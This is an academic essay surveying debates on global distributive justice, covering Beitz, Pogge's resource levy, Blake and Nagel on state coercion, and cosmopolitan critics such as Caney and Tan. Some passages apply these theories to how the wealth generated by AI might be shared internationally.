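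Some critics object that no world authority could enforce such a principle and that few people feel much solidarity with all of humanity. Beitz answers that such obstacles count against an ideal only if nobody could ever remove them. He takes more seriously the practical worry that citizens of a rich country may reasonably refuse to pay without assurance that other rich countries will pay too. He therefore prefers to build redistribution into the rules of trade and finance, for example through lower tariffs for poor countries, because the institutions that run these systems can exclude countries that do not comply.

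### Does justice depend on the volume of trade?

If cooperation creates claims of justice, those claims might seem to depend on how much cooperation there is. Beitz raises this problem himself by imagining two self-sufficient societies, A and B. The worst-off people in A are much better off than those in B. While the societies have nothing to do with each other, A owes B mutual aid but not an egalitarian share. If A then begins to trade some apples for B's pears, it seems absurd that A should suddenly have to share all its wealth, almost all of which its own members produced.

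Beitz doubts that the difference principle should cover only the gains from trade. On that view, if A has 100 units and 3 of them come from trade with B, the principle would govern only those 3 units and whatever B gained. But some regions of the United States are much more closely integrated than the country as a whole, and this doesn't entitle them to keep their wealth from other Americans. He thinks the test is whether people live under a system of institutions that they did not choose and that deeply affects their lives. Occasional barter doesn't create such a system. Once trade, finance and the associated rules do create one, the difference principle can apply in full, even if people in some places use the system less than others.

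This answer improves the question by shifting it from the volume of trade to the effects of institutions, but it still leaves a threshold. Just below the threshold, B can claim mutual aid and fair access to resources, but a small increase in institutional effects entitles B to the full protection of the difference principle. It is hard to see why that increase should matter so much. Beitz admits that he has not entirely solved the problem, and says that every theory about institutions faces some version of it. His fallback is that, even if he is wrong about the threshold, the resource principle still holds and a restricted difference principle still applies to the part of the world's product that comes from international cooperation.

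The British political philosopher Brian Barry (not Christian Barry, who appeared earlier) made a more basic objection in *Humanity and Justice in Global Perspective*. He argued that trade, however extensive, is not the relevant kind of cooperation. The kind of justice he found in Rawls arises when people jointly provide public goods that they all enjoy or insure one another against misfortune, and the buyer and seller of a shipment of copper do neither. Barry thought the United Nations and the World Bank were only rudimentary institutions for cooperation. He also thought rich countries would almost certainly lose from any worldwide insurance scheme, so they had no self-interested reason to join one.

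Beitz replies in his afterword that he never relied on simple exchange, since he had described the financial, legal and political institutions around it. This fairly answers the charge that he confuses trade with cooperation, but it does not show that rich countries gain from joining schemes with poor ones. His better answer to that part of the objection is that a wealthy and healthy citizen might also lose from sharing a welfare state with poorer people, yet Rawls still holds that citizen to the difference principle. So Rawls's theory can't rest on mutual advantage measured from where people happen to start, and depends instead on what they could accept if they started as equals. Barry may well have agreed with much of this. As Beitz notes, Barry was criticizing one route to global redistribution, and his own theory of justice would probably lead to a similar conclusion.

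### From cooperation to moral standing

This answer to Barry changes the argument. If existing advantages should not affect the choice of principles, it is unclear why existing patterns of trade should. Under the 1979 argument, people cut off from the world economy have the weakest claims on it, although isolation may be one reason they are poor. It would also allow a rich country to weaken its obligations by ending its dealings with poor ones.

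*Cosmopolitan ideals and national sentiment* (1983) examines why people resist cosmopolitanism, including their attachment to their nations. In it, Beitz changed his reason for including foreigners in the original position from the fact that they already cooperate with us to the fact that they are moral persons. In Rawls's theory, this means that they can have a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. People in Chad and Canada are moral persons whether or not they trade with each other.

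In the 1999 afterword, Beitz gives interdependence a smaller role in his argument. He now says that the extent of trade makes the principles worth having but doesn't justify them. A world with hardly any trade, capital flows or international law would have no common institutions for the principles to regulate. In the actual world such institutions exist, they affect people largely without their consent, and governments can change them. Beitz therefore thinks we should start from the fact that some global structure is unavoidable and ask which one free and equal persons could accept.

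This removes the odd result that a country can reduce its obligations by trading less, but it also makes the argument less persuasive to Rawls's followers. The older version relied on showing that the world met Rawls's own conditions for when justice applies. The newer version relies on the assumption that people's equal standing entitles all of them to a place in one original position. Someone who limits Rawls's principles to individual countries can accept that people have equal standing but deny that this follows. Simon Caney and others go further and defend equal claims even where people share no institutions.

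In the afterword, Beitz also distinguishes a weak thesis, that some requirement of distributive justice applies to international relations, from a strong thesis, that this requirement is Rawls's difference principle applied globally. He now considers the weak thesis more basic. He supports it with what he calls moral cosmopolitanism, the view that we should judge policies and institutions by impartially considering the claims of everyone they affect. This view is close to equal moral consideration. It does not require a world government or require people to care about strangers as much as about their families.

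In the same year Beitz published a survey of the field, *International Liberalism and Distributive Justice* (1999). It compares social liberals such as Rawls and Miller with laissez-faire liberals, some of whom want to correct the unequal appropriation of natural resources, and with cosmopolitan liberals, who give equal weight to each individual's interests when they design institutions. Beitz counts some theories of basic human rights as cosmopolitan because they justify a minimum standard of living by appealing impartially to individuals, even though they give that minimum special weight and resemble Rawls's view in practice. Someone can therefore be a cosmopolitan and hold only that everyone should have enough.

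In *Rawls's Law of Peoples* (2000), a review of *The Law of Peoples*, Beitz says Rawls differs from cosmopolitans mainly in that he tends to treat a society as a moral agent, with interests of its own and responsibility for what it does over time. This helps to explain why Rawls found his example of the industrial and leisurely countries so persuasive, since a single agent that chose leisure could hardly complain about being poorer. Beitz calls Rawls's book a powerful challenge to cosmopolitanism, and he later described it as an attempt at a third position between the statists and the cosmopolitans.

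### Pogge on nationality and the interests of peoples

Thomas Pogge, a philosopher who studied under Rawls, also proposed applying Rawls's principles worldwide. But in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994) he tried to show that even Rawls's framework in the 1993 essay leads to more equality than Rawls allows. For the sake of argument, he accepted that the parties represent peoples, that every person belongs to exactly one people, and that past conquest and slavery give nobody a claim.

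Rawls had defended national borders by comparing them to those between American states, which are also historical accidents but serve a useful purpose. Pogge replies that it matters enormously whether someone is born Mexican or American, but hardly at all whether they are born in Kansas or Iowa. He asks why national borders should affect people's prospects so much, since the side on which someone is born is as morally arbitrary as their sex, skin colour or parents' wealth. He does not object to the borders themselves, or even to where they run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many commentators saw a tension in Rawls's objecting to the advantages of being born into a rich family but not to those of being born in a rich country.

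Pogge makes three complaints about the world order, each modelled on a standard that Rawls applies within a society:

- Members of different peoples do not have roughly equal chances to influence the international decisions that shape their lives.
- Equally talented and motivated people do not have roughly equal chances of a good education and career if they are born in different societies.
- The international order produces inequalities that do not work to the greatest benefit of the world's worst-off people.

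Pogge accepts all three but defends only the weaker claim that a plausible theory must be sensitive to international inequality in some way.

The main obstacle is Rawls's assumption that a people's only fundamental interest is to keep its own institutions just. Pogge asks what would happen if peoples also cared, even slightly, about their standard of living. Suppose a party does not know whether it represents a country with an income of 100 per head or an equally large one with an income of 10, and that a levy would change these incomes to 99 and 11. The poor country would gain a tenth of its income and the rich one would lose a hundredth. If an extra unit does more for people who have less, the levy is the better prospect for the party. This holds however little the party cares about income, because caring less shrinks the possible gain and loss in the same proportion.

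The calculation leaves out a people's interest in controlling its own affairs. A 1 percent levy would do little harm to that interest, but the harm would grow with the rate.

Pogge also argues that Rawls's two theories do not fit together. In the domestic theory, just institutions exist for the sake of individuals. If the parties to the domestic original position could instruct a delegate to the international one, they would ask for whatever rules best served the people they represented, and these people have an interest in affluence as well as in just institutions. Even a delegate who cared only about just institutions would have some reason to prefer less inequality, because rich foreigners find it easier to bribe officials and influence politics in a poor country. (Pogge later argued more broadly that global rules harm the poor.)

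Nili (2010), in *A Poggean passport for fairness?*, argues that Rawls can consistently decline to apply the difference principle to the world. He reads *A Theory of Justice* as a theory about citizens whose shared public institutions openly affirm their equal rights and so support their self-respect. On this reading, the difference principle grows out of life in a sovereign democracy. Nili grants that Pogge's more economic reading is also plausible, and he thinks *The Law of Peoples* fails anyway, because it is too far removed from the actual world to guide policy. His defence shows that a person can hold both of Rawls's theories without contradiction, but a Mexican could still ask why a border should matter so much.

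Pogge's reply to talk of "redistribution" is also relevant to Freeman's claim that a global tax would reallocate wealth that separate societies had already produced. Pogge denies that there is any natural distribution for a tax to disturb. Rules that let each country keep everything it extracts favour some countries over others, as do rules that require sharing, so both need a justification. This argument is most convincing for oil and minerals, because governments' exclusive control over them comes from international law, and less convincing for income that depends mainly on a country's own schools, courts and taxes.

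### The resource levy

Pogge proposes a global resources tax, which he also calls a dividend. Each people would keep full control of its resources and could leave them in the ground, but it would pay a tax on whatever it extracted. The tax could also cover pollution and some uses of land. Pogge would exempt land used for basic crops, to avoid raising the price of food for the poor. Higher prices would pass part of the tax on to consumers, so Japan would help pay the tax on the oil it imports even though it has none of its own.

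Pogge suggests a levy that would raise up to 1 percent of world product, which was about $270 billion a year when he wrote. Divided equally among the world's poorest billion people, that would have been $270 each. A tax of $2 a barrel on crude oil would have raised about a sixth of the total and added about five cents to the price of a gallon of petrol. He thinks a small levy is enough because present inequalities result from advantages that compounded over decades and centuries, and a modest payment every year could stop such advantages from building up again.

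The money would go first to the governments of the poorest societies, according to their population and income per head. They would receive it as an entitlement rather than a favour from donors. If a government stole it, United Nations agencies or charities could spend it instead, and if nobody could use it well in one country, it would go to another. The aim is for everyone to be able to meet their basic needs with dignity and defend their interests against compatriots and foreigners. If a country refused to pay, all the others would impose duties on its exports. Pogge thinks few countries would risk their trade to avoid a charge of about 1 percent of national income, so the scheme could work without a world government.

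Pogge's spending target is close to Rawls's, but he justifies the levy differently. He would charge peoples for using up a planet to which everyone has some claim, so the charge would continue for as long as they use it.

### Resources, talents or joint products

Neither Beitz nor Pogge asks whether an advanced technology counts as a natural resource, a talent or something people produce together, so applying their arguments to AI goes beyond what they wrote.

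Beitz's resource principle and Pogge's resource levy would both miss most of an AI windfall. Beitz distinguishes what the earth provides from what people add by working together. His principle covers the minerals in the chips and the fuel used to generate the electricity, but not most of the value of a trained model, which people create. Pogge's levy has the same limit because it taxes resource content. He says it would make up much more of the price of petrol than of a ticket to an art museum. Two data centres that burned the same amount of gas would pay the same levy, even if one earned billions and the other earned nothing.

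The comparison with talents is a weaker defence of AI wealth than it may seem. An engineer's skill is part of her, and forcing her to work on a particular project would interfere with her life, whereas a model is separate from its owner, who can sell it, copy it or switch it off. Taxing the owner's profits doesn't stop anyone from developing a talent.

Beitz considers the claim that a nation deserves more because of its superior technology. One argument for this is that rewards encourage invention, which he can accept because the difference principle already allows for incentives. Another is that people are entitled to whatever they create. He answers that talent alone explains little of a person's prosperity, since someone born with the same abilities in a much poorer society would almost certainly have ended up with far less.

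That leaves joint products, the best fit. An AI company may use imported chips, foreign customers and researchers who trained in several countries. It also depends on patent and trade rules that governments negotiate. Beitz observed that multinational corporations with a monopoly on a technology can charge above competitive prices, and he listed transferring technology on favourable terms among the ways to put a global principle into practice. His 1999 survey cites work on how TRIPS, the international agreement on patents and other intellectual property, affects developing countries.

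Even if AI is a joint product, the global difference principle gives a villager whose country supplied neither chips nor customers as strong a claim to the gains as one whose country supplied both. Only Beitz's fallback position makes the amount open to sharing depend on how much of the wealth comes from international cooperation. Applying it would require working out what an AI company would have earned without the rest of the world, and it is hard to see how anyone could do this very precisely.

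The choice between Beitz's arguments matters most for a country that develops AI almost alone. Suppose it uses its own engineers, power and chips, and sells nothing abroad. Under the resource argument, foreigners have a claim only if the country has taken more than its fair share of minerals and fuel. Under the 1979 cooperation argument, they have no claim to the other gains as long as the country really does keep to itself. On Beitz's later view, foreigners have a claim to fair global institutions whether or not they helped, so the country would still be bound by that claim if it closed its borders but other institutions connected it to the rest of the world.

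## Blake and Nagel on why equal shares presuppose a common state

Beitz eventually based his case on people's equal moral standing, which doesn't depend on where they live or whom they trade with. The philosophers Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel accept that everyone has equal standing but deny that this entitles everyone to an equal share. They think a state owes equal shares to the people it rules because it rules them. People it doesn't rule may have other claims on it, but not a claim to an equal share.

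This defence of the domestic limit avoids two weaknesses in Rawls's and Miller's. Blake and Nagel don't hold anyone responsible for being poor, so they don't have to explain why children should bear the consequences of their grandparents' choices. They also make no assumptions about why some countries are rich. They can even accept Beitz's account of how closely the world economy connects people, because they think trade is the wrong kind of connection to require equal shares.

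### Blake on coercion and the worst off

The argument in Blake's *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy* (2001) starts from autonomy, which he understands as people's ability to shape their own lives. It has six steps:

1. Coercion takes away options and subjects one person to another's will. It therefore restricts autonomy and needs a justification that respects the autonomy of the person it constrains.
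2. A state coerces everyone under its laws, all the time.
3. The state cannot simply stop, because without settled and enforced rules nobody could make plans and rely on them. Autonomy itself requires a state.
4. The state must therefore justify its laws to each person it coerces, on terms that person could not reasonably reject.
5. The worst-off people can reasonably reject laws that leave them with less than they might have had, unless the state can justify the inequality to them.
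6. So a state must care about how the shares of the people it coerces compare with one another. It does not coerce foreigners in this way, so it owes them no such concern.

In step 2, Blake counts as coercion not only police and prisons but also tax law and private law, which covers property, contracts and compensation for injuries. A tenant who never commits a crime must still pay her rent, or a court will evict her. Nobody asked her whether she accepts the rules that make someone else the owner of the building.

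Step 5 turns a demand for justification into a demand about shares. Suppose a cleaner and a landlord would each have 3 units of income if there were no law. One legal code would give the cleaner 10 and the landlord 40, while another would give them 14 and 30. The cleaner asks why officials should use force to uphold the first code when they could uphold the second. The landlord can say that even the first code leaves her far better off than having no law, but that doesn't explain why officials should uphold it instead of the second. To answer the cleaner, the state has to compare what different people would get under different laws.

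Blake's argument is unlikely to persuade a critic who agrees that the state owes her an answer but thinks that the landlord's efforts or property rights provide one. It is better suited to readers who already accept something like the difference principle at home and want to know why it should stop at the border.

### Nagel on subjects and authors

Blake denies that foreigners have one particular kind of claim of justice. Nagel goes further in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), holding that no standard between states counts as justice in the full sense.

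Nagel takes part of his argument from Thomas Hobbes. Just institutions need large numbers of people to follow the same rules for a long time. Even people who want to treat one another fairly need some assurance that others will do the same, and a few people who break the rules can wreck the system. Nagel thinks only a government with a monopoly of force can provide this assurance.

This doesn't yet support the domestic limit. As Nagel points out, a cosmopolitan can agree that global justice would require a global government and regret that none exists. To show that there is nothing to regret, Nagel needs a further argument about citizens' relationship to their own laws.

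Citizens are subject to the law, but officials make and enforce it in their name. Nagel therefore calls citizens the "putative joint authors" of the system that coerces them. Their authorship is only supposed, because most people never chose their state. Still, the state expects them to accept its authority even when they disagree with its decisions, and holds them responsible for what it does. If its laws give some of them much worse prospects because of their race or their parents' wealth, they can ask why they should help uphold those laws. Without a good answer, Nagel says, the state's demand for their cooperation would be pure coercion.

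He admits that the result is slightly surprising. Nobody deserves to be born in a particular country, any more than in a particular family, so one arbitrary fact determines who may complain about other arbitrary inequalities. He replies that an inequality can be arbitrary and shape people's whole lives without being unjust. It becomes a matter of justice only when the system behind it also demands the support of the people it affects.

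Immigration law illustrates the difference. It can have an enormous effect on foreigners, but the state doesn't ask them to uphold it. Nagel writes, "Since no acceptance is demanded of them, no justification is required." He means that the state need not explain why it gave their interests less weight than its citizens'. It must still respect their human rights, and it may have to admit people in extreme danger.

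Nagel compares the duty of equality to the duties that come with marriage. Nobody has to marry, but people who marry take on obligations to their spouse that they don't owe everyone else. Similarly, a state owes equal status to anyone who becomes a member, wherever that person comes from, but it has no duty to make everyone a member. He thinks this is enough to treat all people as moral equals.

Nagel finds the choice between cosmopolitanism and his own view difficult, and thinks his own is probably correct. He also observes that his view is very convenient for people in rich countries, but that this doesn't make it false.

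### Urgent needs and cheap technology

When Nagel wrote, about a fifth of the world's people lived on less than a dollar a day, while people in high-income economies had an average of $75 a day. He thought the facts were so grim that justice might be a side issue. In his view, whatever we think about equality, we have a duty to free others from extreme threats if we can do so without seriously sacrificing our own ends. Blake agrees that severe deprivation is an international concern, though his reason is that it threatens people's autonomy.

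How much this duty requires depends partly on the cost of helping, which a new technology can change quickly. Suppose a million people a year catch a deadly but curable infection that only a specialist can diagnose, at $2,000 per patient. An AI system then lets a nurse diagnose it for $20, including the nurse's time and the equipment. The annual cost of diagnosis falls from $2 billion to $20 million. A rich government could then no longer plausibly say that it can't afford to help.

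In this case the duty is mainly about access. If the system's owner charged $500 for each diagnosis, Nagel's principle would give rich governments a reason to negotiate a lower price or pay the difference. It would also give them a reason to pay for the treatment patients need after diagnosis.

Nagel thinks taxes or systematic assessments could raise money for development and emergencies more effectively than voluntary contributions. His view is therefore compatible with a compulsory international charge on AI profits if the money goes to urgent needs. But he expects rich countries to resist, because any authority strong enough to collect the money would face demands to become democratic and to distribute benefits fairly.

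Nagel also applies the duty to trade. He calls it indecent for rich countries to subsidize their farmers in ways that shut out products from poor countries, and he thinks poor countries should be free to compete through their low labour costs. If AI replaced much of the labour they now sell, freer trade would help them less, and rich countries would have to meet the duty in some other way.

This duty is limited, however, because for Nagel humanitarian duties depend on how badly off people are in absolute terms, whereas justice concerns how they fare compared with one another. Once the patients had recovered, they would have no new claim even if the company's profits grew a hundredfold. Nagel accepts that if even the poorest societies reached a decent minimum, there would be no general humanitarian case for redistribution.

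### Rulers who claim no authority

A. J. Julius objects in *Nagel's Atlas* (2006) that Nagel's appeal to authorship could let rulers escape the demands of justice by not claiming to speak for their subjects. Two rulers might enforce the same unequal property law, one saying that he governs on behalf of his people and the other just sending soldiers. On Nagel's view, only the first ruler's subjects seem able to complain that the law is unjust.

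Nagel considers a version of this problem in a note about colonies and military occupations. He answers that a colonial government claiming political authority does not purport to rule by force alone. It expects people to uphold its laws as participants and presents those laws as serving their interests. In that broad sense it acts in their name, so it owes them justice.

Arash Abizadeh, in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (2007), replies that a broader definition of authorship does not remove the problem. If authorship adds anything to coercion, coercion without authorship must be possible. In such cases a tyrant would owe his subjects no justice, and the closer his rule came to slavery, the less anyone could criticize it as unjust.

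Nagel can still condemn the tyrant for violating human rights, which don't depend on shared institutions. That deals with the worst cases, since slaves most urgently need freedom. But it doesn't explain why subjects whose basic rights were secure should lose their claim to equality because their ruler admitted relying on force. Nagel could say that anyone who imposes a whole legal system on people ought to govern in their name, whether or not he claims to. The duty would then come from his power over them, which would make it harder to dismiss the claims of foreigners subject to similar power.

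Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of course notes, identifies another gap. Nagel seems to shift between the claim that people who uphold a society's rules are responsible for the resulting inequalities and the claim that people who must obey the rules have special grounds to complain. If Americans are responsible for the inequalities that American law produces, that explains why they should care about those inequalities, but not why only other Americans may object to them.

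### Coercion at the border

Blake's argument avoids these problems because it doesn't rely on authorship, but it assumes that states don't coerce foreigners in the relevant way. He imagines a state saying to outsiders, "We do not coerce you". Abizadeh answers that states coerce outsiders on a massive scale by keeping them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Eric Cavallero, who argues that powerful states enforce international property norms by invading countries that break them or covertly deposing their governments.

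Blake replies that each form of coercion needs its own justification, so coercing people at the border need not create a duty of equality. Abizadeh then asks what makes domestic coercion special. Its effect on people's lives doesn't set it apart, since many people sell everything they own and risk death to cross borders. Another possible difference is that domestic coercion follows a system of law, while governments deal with foreigners largely at their own discretion. But a state would then owe foreigners less because it coerced them lawlessly, which Abizadeh considers perverse.

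Blake could better answer that the justification should fit what the coercion takes away. Property, contract and tax law together determine much of what a citizen earns and owns, so she can ask about her share. A border takes away the option of moving. A state might justify this by admitting more people or by ensuring that those it excludes have decent options elsewhere, and neither would require equal shares.

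This answer works less well when the border itself maintains the difference in income. Suppose a programmer earns $10 a day at home and could earn $100 for the same work in the next country. The guard who turns her back is also helping to keep her pay at a tenth of what it could be, so she can reasonably ask the state to justify that gap. (Export controls on AI are a less direct case, since they coerce the seller rather than the foreign buyer.)

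### Is a state a precondition or a means?

Global principles of equality may still apply even if no global state exists. Abizadeh distinguishes three ways in which justice might require a basic structure, which a loan can illustrate. A duty to repay arises only if someone has borrowed money, so the loan is an "existence condition". Handing over the money is a "constitutive condition", because it is part of what repayment is. A job may be an "instrumental condition", because the borrower needs wages to repay, but a borrower without a job still owes the money.

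Rawls gives a reason for treating the basic structure as a means to justice. Many transactions, each fair, can gradually concentrate wealth until later transactions are no longer fair. Individuals can't foresee or prevent this, so a society needs institutions such as taxation to correct for it. Abizadeh infers that where people already interact without such institutions, justice demands that they create them. If a just global structure turned out to be impossible, they would still have to pursue justice by the next-best means.

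Abizadeh has a good reply to Freeman, who argued that the difference principle presupposes the kind of political cooperation found within a state. He points out that Rawls's idea of cooperation already includes fair terms. If claims of justice arose only among people who cooperated on fair terms, people would lose those claims by being treated unfairly.

Abizadeh recognizes that the reply has less force against Blake and Nagel. If coercion creates the duty of equality, the duty cannot arise before there is coercion. But the distinction between a means and a precondition does weaken Nagel's appeal to Hobbes. The need for assurance shows that people need a state to achieve justice, which makes the state a means. Only the argument about authorship could make the state a precondition, so the domestic limit in Nagel's theory depends almost entirely on that argument.

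Abizadeh also finds a gap in Blake's logic. Blake argues that state coercion is sufficient to create a duty of equality, but to exclude foreigners he needs to show that it is also necessary. Foreigners might have an egalitarian claim for a reason unrelated to coercion, just as a non-smoker can get lung cancer from something other than smoking. Blake could reply that nobody has found a convincing reason of this kind, but he would then have to answer the cosmopolitans' arguments one by one.

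### The World Trade Organization and duties of inclusion

Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel respond to Nagel in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* ("No Justice Outside the State?", 2006). They focus on organizations such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), which makes and enforces trade rules. Members must accept the rules as a package, and a country that left could lose access to global markets. "Opting out is not a real option", they write (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They therefore think it is almost facetious to tell people who object to a WTO rule to complain to their own government for accepting it.

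Nagel anticipated this objection. He grants that a state can lose a lot by leaving an international organization, but he thinks that even a very strong incentive to join doesn't make an association a government. States negotiate the rules in their own interests and rely on their own power to enforce them. The WTO acts in the name of those states rather than each person whose life its rules affect.

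Nagel also rejects the compromise view that the duty of equality grows gradually as institutions connect people more closely. On that view, he would owe something to the Filipino worker who assembles his computer, though less than he owes to the Californian who picks his lettuce. He doubts that an institution that does not act in everyone's name can create even a weaker claim to equality.

The result is an abrupt threshold. In the comments on *Nagel's Atlas* (2005), a Crooked Timber blog post about Julius's paper, Chris Bertram says it is silly to think that global justice would be wholly inapplicable until the first morning of a world state. According to Bertram, Julius shows that duties to redistribute can instead grow with cooperation across borders. Another commenter, James Wimberley, raises the case of the European Union. EU law gives him a right to live in Spain and binds the Spanish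 courts and parliament, yet the EU is not a state. Nagel treats it as a treaty arrangement in which states have delegated some of their authority. Even if that description is right, EU law binds people directly, and Nagel's two categories make it hard to say what those people owe one another.

Cohen and Sabel argue for duties of inclusion, which lie between charity and equal shares, as an alternative to a diluted form of equality. An organization that makes important rules must give some weight in its decisions to the interests of the people who live under them. It must give them some say and answer their objections with reasons, but it doesn't have to equalize their incomes.

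Suppose a trade agreement made every member protect AI models from copying for twenty years. Nagel's humanitarian duty would require exceptions for medical emergencies. A duty of inclusion would also require the negotiators to consider students and small firms in countries that import the models, even if nobody's life was at risk, and perhaps to shorten the term. A global difference principle would require whatever term was best for the world's worst-off people.

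Cohen and Sabel's reply to Nagel is the most promising. They keep his idea that people who impose rules on others must justify them, but they allow for more than one standard of justification. A foreigner could then object to how a few powerful countries set the rules for AI without having to show that those countries owe him an equal share of the profits. Andrea Sangiovanni and Mathias Risse defend other positions between Nagel's and the cosmopolitans'.

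### What foreigners could still claim

If Blake or Nagel is right, foreigners cannot demand that a country's AI wealth be divided so that the worst-off people in the world benefit most. They can still demand help with urgent needs and respect for their human rights. They can also object if the country harms them, because Nagel says states have a right to be left alone only if they don't harm others. He adds that a state does wrong if it actively helps keep an unjust foreign regime in power. A government that supplied a dictator with AI for surveillance could therefore wrong his subjects, even though it owed them no share of its income.

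The argument also doesn't show that sharing more would be wrong. In the earlier example, a country could raise the group abroad from 2 units to 6 by taking 6 units from its richer citizens, while its poorer citizens kept their 14. Both Blake's and Nagel's views allow this. A government may have good reasons to make such a transfer even if foreigners can't demand it as a matter of justice.

The country's poorer citizens might object that the 6 units should go to them instead. If the foreigners already have enough to escape severe need, Blake and Nagel give the citizens the stronger claim, because only citizens can demand equality from their government. But if the foreigners are starving, Nagel can hardly say that a rich country should finish equalizing incomes at home before it helps them, since he describes global inequality as morally less urgent than extreme poverty.

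## Caney and Tan on equal claims without shared institutions

Nagel and Blake think people can demand equal shares only from those who live under the same state. In 1979 Beitz thought a common world economy was enough. All three assumed that people can claim equal shares from one another only if some institution connects them. Simon Caney, a British political philosopher, rejects this assumption. He thinks people have such claims because they are human beings with needs and an interest in running their own lives. Institutions can help satisfy these claims, but they don't create them.

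### Two societies with no contact

In *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Caney imagines two societies, one prosperous and one extremely poor, that know of each other but have never had contact. He compares two people, one from each society, who have the same abilities and needs and work equally hard. The person in the prosperous society receives far more, only because she was lucky enough to live there. Caney can find no reason to call this fair.

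The case challenges cosmopolitans such as Pogge as well as statists. Pogge called nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race or class. Caney (2009) replies in *Cosmopolitanism and Justice* that the same is true of belonging to an economic system. A child no more chooses to be born inside a trading network than in Canada. If her nationality should not determine her prospects, it is hard to see why her country's trade links should.

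Miller objects that cosmopolitans use "morally arbitrary" in two senses. It can mean that people are not responsible for a characteristic, or that nobody should treat them differently because of it. The second does not follow from the first. For example, people are usually not responsible for being in need, but we should treat them differently by helping them. Caney answers that cosmopolitans object to worse opportunities, not to different treatment. His principle supports helping people in need because this is a way to prevent them from having worse opportunities.

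He also argues, without appealing to luck, that someone might deserve more because she is needy, works hard or has cleaned the sewers, but not because she is Swedish. This argument can appeal to people who think the talented deserve what they earn. But Blake would say that living under Swedish law is a reason for someone to get more, at least when her claim is against the Swedish state.

Caney therefore has to show that state coercion does not explain why citizens are owed equal shares. He agrees that a state must justify coercing people, but thinks it can do so by respecting their human rights, giving them a fair chance to take part in making the laws, and explaining its decisions. None of this requires equal incomes. The reply weakens Blake's argument but does not quite defeat it, because the cleaner in the earlier example could vote for the other legal code, lose, and still ask why officials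 enforce the one that gives her less.

### Equal opportunity across borders

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Caney prefers a global principle of equal opportunity to one that equalizes resources. Miller opposes the equal opportunity principle in *Against global egalitarianism* (2005), where he defines it as the idea that people of similar talent and motivation should have equivalent sets of opportunities, whatever society they belong to. Under this principle, an able and determined student in Malawi should have as good a chance of a rewarding career as an equally able and determined one in Norway. Their incomes may still differ if one becomes a surgeon and the other chooses to work part-time.

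This makes equal opportunity different from a global difference principle. If an arrangement gave Norwegians much better chances but also raised the incomes of the world's poorest people as far as possible, the difference principle on its own would allow it, while equal opportunity would rule it out.

Miller again objects mainly that opportunities are hard to compare across cultures. In *Equality of Opportunity Globalized?*, Darrel Moellendorf defends the principle against this kind of criticism and derives it from equal respect for everyone's autonomy.

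Caney poses a dilemma about the minimum that Rawls and Miller each guarantee. If it is low, people can be left barely above subsistence because of decisions made by an elite they opposed. If it is high, Caney says, their position becomes much harder to distinguish from egalitarian cosmopolitanism. The first half is convincing, but in the second Caney underestimates how unequal people can be when they all have enough. Every country could reach a generous minimum while one used AI to become ten times as rich as the rest. Miller would not consider that gap unjust in itself, but Caney would if it gave equally talented and motivated people unequal opportunities.

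### What a person could reasonably reject

Pablo Gilabert and Kok-Chor Tan reach similar conclusions by asking which arrangements a person could reasonably reject. The test comes from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that people should act on principles they can justify to one another. Blake also used a version of it, but applied it to the people a state coerces.

In *From Global Poverty to Global Equality* (2012), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilabert argues that people have reason to reject any global distribution that gives them less access to important advantages than others have. He calls this view "humanist egalitarianism" and applies it to everyone, whether or not they trade with each other or share a government.

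*Contractualism and Poverty Relief* explains that whether someone can reasonably reject a rule always depends both on their own reasons for rejecting it and on what others could say against the alternative. Suppose that under one rule a villager has $1,000 a year and an engineer abroad has $100,000, while under another they have $3,000 and $98,000. The villager's objection to the first rule is clearly stronger than the engineer's objection to the second. Now suppose the villager has $60,000 under the first rule and $62,000 under the second. He still has less than the engineer under both rules, but the two objections are much closer in strength. Scanlon's test therefore supports relieving poverty more easily than it supports equality. To defend equality, Gilabert needs the further premise that having less than others for an arbitrary reason is itself a weighty complaint.

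Tan's version starts from the fact that states expect outsiders to respect their sovereignty and territory. Tan argues that states are entitled to this respect only if the global order is one that the people subject to it could not reasonably reject, and that people can reasonably reject an order that turns arbitrary facts about them into advantages for some and disadvantages for others. This challenges Nagel's claim that a state does not ask foreigners to accept its immigration law. A border guard might not ask a migrant to approve of the law, but the state does expect her to treat the border as legitimate.

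Tan (2011), in *Luck, institutions, and global distributive justice*, develops the point with the example of someone born south of the Rio Grande. Her birthplace is a natural fact, neither just nor unjust. If people could move freely, it might hardly matter which side of the river had more resources. Her birthplace becomes a disadvantage because laws restrict her movement, assign the resources to governments, and regulate trade and patents. Tan calls his view institutional luck egalitarianism because he objects only to how institutions turn luck into advantage or disadvantage.

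Unlike Caney and Gilabert, Tan requires shared institutions, but he requires less of them than most of his opponents do. The institutions need not be democratic or form a state. Beitz's 1979 argument started from trade and investment, but Tan can object to rules that keep someone out even if she has never traded with the people inside.

### The Atlantis case

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the more radical view, that equality is owed to people simply as human beings, with an example it credits to Blake's *Global Distributive Justice* (2012). In the example, the world has become fully just, by whatever standard one prefers, when the island of Atlantis rises from the sea. Each of its inhabitants owns a few diamonds, which make them much richer than the average person elsewhere. The radical view seems to require the Atlanteans to share their diamonds. The encyclopedia presents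 this as hard to accept, since a just world would have become unjust only because we learned that some strangers were better off than we were.

Caney could reply that the discovery did not create the inequality. If equality matters among all human beings, the world was already unequal before Atlantis emerged, and the discovery only made it possible to reduce that inequality. This reply removes the paradox, but it would still give people who already live well a claim against strangers who had done nothing to them.

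Diamonds also complicate the test, because they make the Atlanteans rich only if outsiders buy them, which would create trade. A medicine would be a better example. Suppose the Atlanteans live in good health to 110 and everyone else to 85, and that the Atlanteans would lose almost nothing by sharing the recipe. Most people would probably think they should share it. But equal moral consideration already explains why, since outsiders would gain far more than the Atlanteans would lose. To isolate the value of equality, suppose the supply is fixed, so that each extra year for an outsider takes a year from an Atlantean. Someone who values equality for its own sake would still favour a transfer, but it is much less obvious that the outsiders could demand one.

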